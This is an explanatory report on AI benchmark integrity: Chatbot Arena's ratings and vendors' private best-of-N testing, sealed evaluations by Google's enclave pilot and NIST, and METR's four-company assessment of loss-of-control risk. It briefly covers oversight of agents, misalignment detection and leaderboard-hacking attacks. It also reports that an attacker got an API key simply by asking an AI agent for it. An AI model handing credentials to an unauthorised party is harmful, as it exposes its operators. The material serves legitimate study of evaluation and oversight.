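Chatbot Arena relies on the public, whereas MLPerf relies on engineers from rival companies to catch one another's mistakes. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website compare answers from two AI models without knowing which companies made them. University researchers launched the site in May 2023, and in 2025 it became a company, now called Arena. By late May 2025, Arena had collected more than 3 million votes and tested more than 400 public models. It had also run more than 300 tests of models that vendors had not yet released. Vendors could see the results of these tests and keep them private.

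### How votes become a rating

A visitor types a question and gets two answers side by side from unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Because visitors ask whatever they like, vendors have no fixed list of questions to memorise. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* that he liked the leaderboard because it captured models' "vibes", which ordinary tests tend to miss.

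Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors that meet in pairs. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, the chance that a voter prefers A is:

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Suppose A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200. Then (b − a)/400 is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64. A should win about 64 of every 100 votes that are not ties. With a 10-point lead, it would win about 51.

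A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the votes most likely. If A and B were the only models and A had won 64 percent of the votes, A would be rated 100 points higher. The method can also compare two models that were never paired against each other, as long as votes involving other models connect them. People often call the results Elo ratings, after the chess system that uses the same scale, although the site replaced Elo's method in December 2023.

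Each rating has a margin of error. A model's rank depends on how many other models are clearly better, so a lead of a few points may not change the ranking.

### The Llama 4 variant that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of AI models that anyone can download. A version of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on the leaderboard, but Arena's visitors had voted on a different version from the one Meta released. The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged optimising a version for the benchmark.

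In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The entry's name included the word "Experimental", but few readers would have taken this to mean that the model was not available to them. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes for public review, promised to update its rules and added the downloadable Maverick, which ranked much lower.

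A software company that chose Maverick for its high rank would have got a different model from the experimental version people had voted for, though the votes themselves may have been fair. Arena was also partly responsible for the mismatch, since it had placed an unreleased model on its public leaderboard.

### Counting the hidden models

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested many more versions in private. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had a stake in the argument because its models also appear on the leaderboard. The Logic reports that Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had already questioned whether the test suited the business customers the company wants.

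In a passage that Willison quotes, the researchers say their investigation began when one of their open models seemed to appear in fewer votes than rival companies' models. They raised this with Arena's organisers in November 2024 and learned that some vendors were privately testing several versions of a model.

The study draws on about 2 million battles (Arena's word for a comparison between two models) involving 243 models from 42 vendors. Arena had published most of these records or shared them with Cohere, but they left out the private tests. The researchers therefore used a program to collect another 5,864 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day.

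In these battles, the program asked both models who they were and who had trained them. A model code-named "kronus", for example, replied that it was Llama, trained by Meta. The program then asked something easy, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the exercise should not have affected the ratings.

Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. The start-up Reka had one, and the researchers found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

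A model's replies about its identity are weak evidence of who made it, as the researchers acknowledge. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta had the code names "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", and the researchers had between one and four identifying replies from each. These replies included the name Llama but not the name of the company that trained the model. Other companies build products on Llama, so some of the seven may not have been Meta's. Some of Arena's own experimental systems produced replies identifying them as ChatGPT. The figure of 27 is therefore an estimate, but Arena did not dispute it in its published reply, and even 20 versions would give a vendor plenty to choose from.

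### How much luck adds to the best of ten

Suppose a vendor privately tests ten versions of a model that are all equally good. Their ratings will still differ, because each one depends on a limited number of votes. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a version's share of wins will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points. Near 50 percent, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the typical error (one standard deviation) is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

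The vendor then publishes only the highest of the ten ratings. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each rating has a 93.3 percent chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The highest rating is below that threshold only if all ten are, which has a probability of 0.933 to the power of ten, or about 50 percent. So about half the time, the published rating is at least 1.5 standard deviations too high.

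The same reasoning gives the average error of the highest rating. The chance that one rating is less than z standard deviations above the truth is Φ(z), so the chance that all ten are is Φ(z)^10. The average error is the integral of z · 10 · Φ(z)^9 · φ(z) over all z, where φ is the height of the bell curve. This is about 1.54 standard deviations, or 17 rating points after 1,000 votes. The table lists the average false gain for other numbers of versions.

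| Equally good versions tested | Average excess, in standard deviations | Rating points after 1,000 votes each | Rating points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

These gains are modest. A 17-point lead means winning about 52 percent of votes instead of 50. But when many models have similar ratings, 17 points can move a model past several competitors.

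All of this gain is false, because the ten versions in this example are equally good. In practice, a vendor's versions differ, and private testing can help it find a better one. Suppose the true ratings of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 1,000 votes, which adds a sampling error of about 11 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 35 points above the vendor's average version.

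The 35 points divide into a real gain and a false one in proportion to the two squared figures, 400 and 121. About 27 points are real, because the chosen version is better at winning votes, and about 8 are luck. More votes reduce the false gain but not the real one. With 3,000 votes for each version, the false gain falls to 3 points and the real gain rises to 29.

Even the real gain only means that Arena's visitors like the model's answers more. Voters may prefer a friendly, confident answer to a correct one, and a vendor that tests many versions can find the one that pleases them most. The Decoder quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday use although it ranked much lower on Arena. He also noticed that small models with little world knowledge ranked near the top.

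### Why blind voting did not prevent this

Blind voting hides the vendors' names from visitors in each battle, so all 27 of Meta's versions could have received fair ratings. The bias arises afterwards, when a vendor that can see all its ratings chooses which version to make public.

A vendor that withdraws its only product is missing from the table, but a vendor that withdraws 26 of 27 versions is still listed, with a rating that is probably too high.

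The code names also hid the practice from the public. A visitor who saw "kronus", "gaia" and "rhea" in the same week could not tell that they probably came from one company without asking the models themselves.

### The simulation and the live test

In the first version of their study, the researchers estimated the effect with a simulation in which the best of 20 private versions gained about 100 points. Arena objected, and a later simulation, which generates individual battles and calculates ratings from them, puts the gain at about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper still gives a gain of 100 points from just ten private versions.

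If 20 versions were equally good, luck alone would raise the top score by about 20 points with 1,000 votes each, or about 12 points with 3,000. Most of the 50 points must therefore come from the differences in quality that the researchers built into the simulation.

The researchers also tried the strategy on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Both scores had margins of error of about ±20 points, so identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a vendor allowed to publish only the higher score would still have benefited from the gap.

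The second test used two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. The 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so part of it is probably real. Cohere's staff had considered both versions good candidates for release, which suggests vendors can learn something useful from the votes.

Two pairs of models are enough to show that the strategy can work, but not how much Meta gained from it. Estimating the gain would require the ratings of all Meta's private versions, which are not public.

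### Who got the votes and the questions

A private test also gives the vendor access to visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the data on the site and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had received a combined 29.7 percent. Entering more versions increases a vendor's share. When Cohere went from one version to three, the proportion of questions it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

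These questions are valuable because visitors repeat themselves. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see whether such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. The copy whose training data was 70 percent Arena material won 49.9 percent. This copy did slightly worse than the first on a general knowledge test, so it had probably learned to handle Arena's kind of question without improving more broadly.

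The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34 percent of the battles that the researchers collected, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3 percent. Each figure is the highest from many daily samples of only 100 to 200 battles, and picking the highest inflates it somewhat, but the difference is still much too large to be chance.

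Arena listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. Retirement can distort a ranking if visitors' interests change. A model that writes good code cannot benefit from a rise in coding questions if it no longer gets votes. The researchers argued that this mostly hurt open models, but the difference was fairly small, with 88 percent of open-weight models retired or inactive compared with 80 percent of proprietary ones.

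### How Arena replied

Arena published a point-by-point reply. Its strongest objection was to the simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, points out that the researchers chose the amount of variation themselves and that this choice determined the result. The note also objects, correctly, that the simulation mixes the choice of a better version with random error, and that only random error is a problem. The study's formula counts both as bias, which is why the researchers conclude that the bias would remain even with unlimited votes, although the remainder would be the real gain from choosing a better version.

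The formula also exaggerates the effect of luck, because its approximation is accurate only for very large numbers of versions. For ten versions it gives 2.15 standard deviations, but the correct figure is 1.54.

Arena estimated the false gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table above. It added, correctly, that the gain disappears as new votes come in, but this takes time. Arena said it had been publishing ratings for privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of the private test. On launch day, when a high rank attracts the most attention, all the votes could therefore predate the vendor's choice of version. With 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would be rated about 17 points too high.

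Arena said that the scores of the two identical copies were within the margin of error and so did not show that the same model could get substantially different results. This is correct, but the complaint about selection remains valid, because choosing the higher of two scores produces a bias even when they differ only by chance.

Both sides have a point about favouritism. Arena said that any vendor could test as many versions as Arena's system could handle, that large companies had more models to test, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all vendors could test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear and that some small vendors may not have known they could.

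Arena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The comparison leaves out Meta. Several of Cohere's entries were part of the researchers' experiment, and Cohere had never entered a private version before that experiment.

Two of Arena's other objections concern the interpretation of the study's figures. Arena said that open models made up 40.9 percent of its leaderboard, and that the study arrived at 8.8 percent by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The lower figure is defensible for open-source models in the strict sense, but it would mislead anyone who counts every downloadable model as open. Arena was also right that the 112 percent improvement from training on its data came from ArenaHard, where another AI model judges the answers. The study did not measure any improvement on the live site.

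Arena did not deny that vendors could test several versions and publish one. In a post quoted by The Logic, it said such testing helps vendors find the version "our community likes best". That is a reasonable service to vendors, but readers of the leaderboard need to know how many versions each vendor tried.

### The rules now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy. A vendor can enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. The test continues until the rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the vendor withdraws the model. Arena then gives the results to the vendor alone and removes the model from the site. The policy does not require Arena to tell the public that the test took place.

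The rule is much stricter for a model that is already public. Once testing begins, Arena will not pause or stop it, and it will publish the score, much as NIST does with face recognition software.

The table compares the researchers' main proposals with the current policy.

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no withdrawals | Vendors can withdraw unreleased models, and only they see the results |
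| Limit the number of private versions per vendor and disclose how many each has tested | No fixed limit beyond what the system can handle, and no promise to disclose the number |
| Set clear criteria for retiring models, with equal treatment of open and proprietary ones | Examples of reasons for retirement, and a public list of retired models |
| Show most often the models whose ratings are least certain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments that Arena can make |

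Arena has done more to prevent another Llama 4 episode. A vendor that wants a rating published at launch, before the model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also announce publicly that the release will follow within two weeks, and keep the model available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena will remove it from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

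Arena has also addressed the false gain from luck. In its reply to the study, it promised that if a vendor had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the rating as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena introduced a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label applies to any model that has been tested anonymously, which is better than the original plan, but Arena now requires only "enough" new votes and does not give a number.

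The policy also does not make clear whether the old votes still count once the label comes off. Suppose the highest-rated of ten equally good versions starts with 1,000 votes and a rating that is 17 points too high. After 3,000 new votes, the error falls to about 4 points if Arena pools all the votes, and to zero on average if it uses only the new ones. Arena can leave out old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the ratings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it does not explain why.

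In July 2025 Arena also began giving more weight to battles involving models that appear less often, which should reduce the effect of unequal exposure on the ratings. This weighting does not change how many questions each vendor collects. The policy still lets Arena share conversations from private tests with the vendor. At least 20 percent of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80 percent could include an unreleased one.

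A smaller change affects the common method. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let vendors choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model follows in every conversation. A vendor could have used it to make a model chattier for Arena's visitors than for its own customers. The current policy neither mentions nor forbids this option.

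### Evidence from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 count of private versions, so it is hard to tell whether vendors now test fewer of them. Arena's changelog lists hundreds of models added to its leaderboards in 2026, but not the versions that vendors tested and dropped.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that dishonest voters or vendors could raise the rank of nearly every model studied, even when the leaderboard's operators treated all vendors impartially. They also found it surprisingly easy to work out which model had written an answer. That weakens blind voting, because someone who recognises a model can deliberately vote for it. However, they simulated these attacks on an older set of about 100,000 votes. They neither showed that anyone had manipulated the live site nor tested the filters that Arena has since added against suspicious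 voting.

Arena has found another weakness in its blind votes. Since March 2026 it has turned some ordinary conversations with a single model into battles between two unnamed ones. Models did better in these battles if they came from the same company as the model the visitor had been talking to, perhaps because their answers fitted the earlier conversation. Arena now estimates this advantage and removes it from the ratings, along with an advantage it found for the answer shown on the left.

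*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a paper from MIT, addresses best-of-N selection. Using simulations based on Arena's data, it confirms that vendors can sometimes improve their rank by entering near-copies of the same model. It proposes that each vendor rank its own models and that the site use this order to correct the ratings. If the version a vendor ranked seventh out of ten got the highest score, the site would treat part of that score as luck.

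In the paper's simulations of this system, vendors gained little from entering copies, and the overall ranking became more accurate when vendors ranked their own models correctly. Vendors could keep testing as many versions as they like, so they might find the proposal more acceptable than a strict limit. Arena's current policy does not include the proposal.

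## Sealed tests: keeping the questions from the vendor and the model from the evaluator

Arena shares visitors' questions with vendors, which can use them to train their models. An evaluator that wants to reuse its questions therefore has to keep them from the vendors. Two programmes announced in the summer of 2026 try to do this. In a pilot with Google DeepMind, outside evaluators tested a Gemini model inside an encrypted machine, which was supposed to hide the questions from Google and the model from the evaluators. NIST asks vendors to submit their models and runs them on data it does not release.

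### Why one side usually takes a risk

Suppose the institute in the invented lease study sends its 200 sealed questions over the internet to Brill's product, where they arrive as readable text. Even if Brill has promised in good faith to keep no copies, the questions could end up in a log that its engineers later use for training. This would cause *contamination*, which means that a model has seen the test questions before the test. If 40 questions leaked this way and Brill's next version got all 40 right, its score would rise from 74 to about 79 percent, even if the product were no better with leases.

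Contamination seems to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Google pilot, cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that contamination's effect on scores grows with model size.

The institute could avoid the problem by running Brill's model on its own computers, but Brill would then have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Trask and colleagues know of no vendor that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

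### How the Gemini test worked

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. The pilot tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so it did not compare rival products. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

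| Organisation | What it held | What the encryption should hide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code that runs them | The prompts and the model's responses |
| AVERI | The AILuminate prompts and the responses to them | The weights |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | Its own prompts and the responses to them | The weights |
| Google Cloud | The machine on which the tests ran | Everything in the machine's memory |

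The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them.

The machine was a *secure enclave*, a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even its owner cannot read what it is working on. It had an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. In outline, such a test goes as follows:

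1. When the enclave starts, it creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in its memory.
2. It computes a fingerprint, called a *hash*, of each piece of software as it loads. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the fingerprints with a key based on secret numbers that its manufacturer burned into it. Both sides can then check that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
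4. The vendor uploads its model and the evaluator its prompts. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the uploads and runs nothing until both sides have approved the code.
5. The enclave releases the results to whichever side the two have chosen, or to both. It then shuts down, which destroys the key.

The vendor's code can be as secret as its weights, but code that the evaluator can't read might copy the prompts and send them out. OpenMined lets a vendor black out parts of its code. The software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

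The partners call the test "double-blind". In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who got the drug. AVERI's staff knew they were grading Gemini, so the pilot's scoring was not blind.

### What rested on trust

The check on hidden code was incomplete in the pilot. A complete check would have required Google to rebuild the software that runs Gemini from openly available parts, and the team decided that this was too much work. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that some of Google's code would run without AVERI inspecting it or the software checking it against the approved list.

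The evaluators also had to trust Google, which owned both the machine and the model under test. In theory, an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but that is less reassuring when the provider has an interest in the result. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint.

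There is no sign that Google saw any prompts, and obtaining them would have been much harder than reading an ordinary log. But Isaac and colleagues write that they can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stays private, without mentioning the unchecked code. Trask and colleagues disclose it near the end of the technical report.

The technical report omits the scores, the number of prompts and whether Google learned how its model had done. Readers can tell that the procedure ran from start to finish, but not how safe Gemini is. Half of the 30 authors work at Google, including Andrew Trask, who is also at OpenMined, so the people who judged the procedure a success had helped to build it.

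The partners describe the model as "frontier-class", which is generous. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview version to 17 June 2025, more than a year before the announcement, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) lists the launch of Gemini 3.7 Flash in the same month as the pilot. An older, smaller model is a sensible choice for a first attempt, because the largest models need many chips working together and the pilot used only one H100.

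### Was it the first of its kind?

Isaac and colleagues call the pilot the world's first double-blind evaluation "of a proprietary, frontier class AI model". The qualifier is necessary because enclaves had hosted AI tests before.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. The trial used the same kind of NVIDIA chip as the Gemini pilot and an earlier version of the same approach, but it put no confidential material at risk. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes on a group call, including 71 seconds of computing. Microsoft owned the machine, so in that one respect the trial was more independent than the Gemini pilot.

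MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI, is a closer precedent. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that it had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google enclave. The Gemini pilot seems to be new in using the real weights of a commercial language model from one organisation and a real secret benchmark from another. The claim of novelty is probably correct if read that narrowly.

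OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* goes further and says that in every earlier AI evaluation, one side had to risk exposure. The pilot greatly reduced that risk for the evaluators, but some remained because of the unchecked code.

### NIST's sealed data

NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July, a month before the Gemini pilot became public. Testing starts in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Anyone who accepts the rules can volunteer, either by supplying a secret dataset and a task or by submitting a model. Vendors therefore have no say in the questions, and data owners can see how the best models handle their data without releasing the data.

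NIST's *FAQs* say it treats submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. Because this protection depends on NIST's own rules, vendors must trust the agency, as developers do in its face recognition tests and as the eye-screening vendors trusted the NHS.

AITE began with three image tasks, which NIST's *AITE Overview* lists along with the number of test items. The scores below are for a single model and come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better. The last column, calculated from NIST's scoring formulas, gives the score of a system that does not use the images.

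| Task | Test items | What the model must judge | Model's score | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that can trap single electrons) | 641 images | How likely it is that the image shows no dot, one or two | 0.27 | At most 0.22 |
| Human genome | 10,000 images | Whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Whether a public safety event is taking place | 0.07 | 1.00 |

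On the first two tasks, the model did worse than guessing. A coin toss gets half of the genome answers wrong. If a quantum dot image shows one dot, the correct probabilities are 0, 1 and 0. A system that always answers one third for each is off by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the average of the squares of these errors is 0.22. The model's errors on both tasks are too far above the guessing level to be bad luck, going by NIST's margins of error.

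NIST calls the model "Example Model 1" and says only that it is open source and dates from autumn 2025. As of August 2026 it was the only model with results, so AITE was not yet comparing rivals either, though that is its purpose. In a road map for the programme, NIST (2026) promises to identify models by name and to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score. It also intends to post the results of all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them.

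That promise seems to prevent a vendor from withdrawing after submitting a model. The road map doesn't mention withdrawal, but the separate agreement that participants must accept may cover it. NIST has stricter written rules for another programme, NIST GenAI. Everyone who registers for a challenge must make at least one valid submission, and NIST may publish participants' names beside their results. Participants may not use their rankings in advertising, which would rule out most of the announcements that followed the DHS rallies.

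### What sealing does and doesn't prevent

| Problem | Gemini pilot | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Encryption hides the prompts from the vendor, apart from the gaps described above | NIST runs the models itself and does not release the data |
| Leaks of the vendor's technology | Encryption hides the weights from the evaluator | NIST receives the model and undertakes to protect it |
| Repeated attempts | No stated limit, but both sides must approve each run | No limit in the road map, but NIST posts all results |
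| A tested model that differs from the one on sale | No published check of the weights | No published check |

Trask and colleagues introduce their work with the 27 private versions that Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta on Chatbot Arena. But hiding the questions would not stop a vendor from testing 27 versions in an enclave and announcing the best. The evaluator has to approve every run, though, so it would know how many versions were tested and could publish the number.

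AITE's promise to post every result is a better defence, because readers can see the low scores too. But vendors can still use repeated entries to tune their models to the hidden data, so if AITE attracts many vendors, NIST will probably need to limit entries, as it does in its face recognition tests.

Enclaves could also change what a vendor knows when it withdraws. Whoever sets up the enclave can switch it off at any time, so a vendor that sets one up could in effect withdraw in the middle of a test. If only the evaluator receives the results, the vendor would have to decide whether to withdraw without knowing its score.

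Neither programme has published a way to confirm that the tested model is the one customers get, a problem that arose with Llama 4. In the Gemini test, evaluators could check fingerprints of the enclave's software, but they were not allowed to see the model's weights. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights Google loaded were the ones used in its public service.

A vendor could solve this by running its commercial service in an enclave as well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that does so and publishes a policy that anyone can verify, listing the approved versions of the model and its standing instructions. Customers could compare those with the versions an evaluator tested. A simpler check would be to ask the sealed model and the public one the same harmless questions and see whether their answers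 differ more than chance would explain.

### A secret test can still be a poor one

Even a perfectly sealed test may measure the wrong thing. MLCommons warns that AILuminate's prompts are artificial, that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts, and that a model that does well is not necessarily safe.

AITE's public safety task is a clearer example. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that an event is taking place 1 percent of the time. The resulting score is:

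miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

The score multiplies the false alarm rate by 20 × 0.99/0.01, or 1,980. A product that detects every event but raises two false alarms in the test's 3,000 sets of images has a false alarm rate of at least 2 in 3,000, so it scores at least 1.32. A product that always answers "no" misses every event but gets a better score, 1.00. NIST penalises false alarms because a dispatcher has to review the images, but most emergency services would surely rather review two extra sets than miss every fire. If the score weighted a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the multiplier would be about 5 and the first product would win easily.

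The test material also limits what the scores mean. The public safety videos are scripted and mostly filmed from a distance, so a model might do better or worse with real emergencies. NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) explains that the images come from difficult regions of the genome. The example model's 56 percent error rate therefore doesn't show how often it would err in routine laboratory work, much as the Stanford study's hallucination rates didn't show how often models would hallucinate in everyday legal research.

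NIST warns that AITE has few datasets and tasks, and that results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". Elsewhere, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Sealing the questions protects the benchmark score from contamination, but the estimate of accuracy on the wider set also depends on how well the evaluator chose the questions.

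Secrecy can make a poor test harder to recognise. The Vals study of legal research had two questions with the wrong jurisdiction, and readers could not have found such mistakes in questions they never saw. In the Gemini pilot, Google could not see the responses either, so it could not dispute a grade or find out what to fix. MLPerf's test material is public, so its vendors can check one another's work in detail.

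An evaluator can reduce this drawback by keeping only the test items secret. NIST publishes its scoring formulas, so outsiders can notice the odd weighting of false alarms. It also explains how it produced the correct answers. For the quantum dots, NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) reports that four experts independently inspected all the labelled diagrams. Evaluators could also publish their questions once they stop using them, so that vendors and buyers can look for mistakes, though by then many of the tested products will be out of date.

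## Four frontier AI companies in one risk assessment

The evaluators in the Gemini pilot agreed to test a model without seeing its weights or all of its code. In another 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, far more access than they usually give evaluators. This included access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies use these models. METR wanted to assess the risk that companies lose control of their own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

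### How the pilot worked

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, METR then tested each company's models, reviewed non-public information about their abilities and the company's safety measures, and wrote a private report for each company. In May 2026 it published a single report of more than 300 pages on all four.

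The companies also let METR read the reasoning that their models write out before answering. After receiving the private reports, they could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to METR's posts on X as collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Because this approval covered evidence and not conclusions, METR could still publish a judgement that rested partly on facts it had to leave out, but readers would have to take that judgement on trust.

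Neal & Leroy do not say whether a company could withdraw after reading its private report, or whether METR would then have told the public about the withdrawal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary of the project for donors, does not say either. These terms matter because a company that withdraws at that stage knows what it is keeping out of the public report.

METR's website lists five companies as partners in piloting "frontier risk assessments", but the public report covers four, omitting Amazon. The omission is unexplained. Amazon could have been assessed separately or could have withdrawn, and the list is not evidence of either.

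### Why this was not a ranking

METR asked whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems, whereas the law firm in the invented lease study wanted to know whether to buy from Arden or Brill. METR's summary gives the main conclusions for AI companies as a group. METR doesn't rank the companies or give them scores they could advertise. A company therefore has less reason to fear taking part than Corvo did, although it still has secrets to protect.

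The pooled answer is less useful to anyone who has to deal with a particular company. Suppose three companies check 90 percent of their agents' work and the fourth checks 10 percent. The average of 70 percent describes none of them, and a regulator would need to know which company checks only 10 percent. Some pooled findings also depend heavily on who takes part. If only one company did no checking, its silent withdrawal would reverse an evaluator's finding that at least one company did none.

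METR also assessed companies at a point in time, whereas evaluators of frontier models have mostly tested a single model around its public release. METR considers periodic assessments much more promising for detecting *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. A company may use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. LexisNexis objected that the evaluator in the Vals study had tested an old version. Periodic assessments weaken this objection because METR examines what the company is using at the time.

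### Code names and closed channels

A company that shares an unreleased model risks letting a rival learn what the model can do or when it will launch. METR therefore sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and labels its documents and chat channels with their level. The strictest rules cover information about unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR tests them and who developed them. Only the researchers working on a test can see the model's output.

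METR gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when both people in a conversation know who made the model, and they call the company the "playful-panda lab". The DHS aliases hide vendors from people who read the results, while METR's code names hide them from its own staff and from anyone who overhears a conversation.

METR also warns its staff about less obvious leaks. A meeting title can appear on the display outside a conference room, and a forecast on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR does *not* have access to something can help outsiders work out what it does have. The precaution makes sense, but it means METR may not answer if someone asks whether a fifth company refused to take part. The English eye-screening researchers, by contrast, published the name of every vendor they invited.

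Staff may say that one company's model did better than another's on certain tasks, but METR tells them not to comment on companies based on non-public information. This especially limits what can be said by the researchers who know most about how the four companies differ.

### Two security incidents

METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that attackers had targeted it twice that year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using a largely AI-written app. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key (a code that gives software access to a model) and got it. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

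METR was slow to notice because its tests often produce heavy traffic and strange error messages. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill in which it could have spotted the problem. But the key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive because of the rule that limits who can see what.

METR came closer to a serious leak in May. While attackers were probing its systems, a bug in its public viewer for test transcripts exposed a database of unpublished results. METR had accidentally included in it some output from sensitive models, a category that covers private models and hidden reasoning. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR had taken the faulty service offline after a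 tip-off about the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

This happened in the same month that METR published the four-company report, so METR was probably holding confidential material from all four companies. METR believes nobody reached its most sensitive information, such as model designs, training methods and release dates. It has since hired a security lead and moved its public websites onto separate systems. An evaluator that works with several rivals needs such protection more than most organisations of its size, because one break-in could expose confidential information from all of them.

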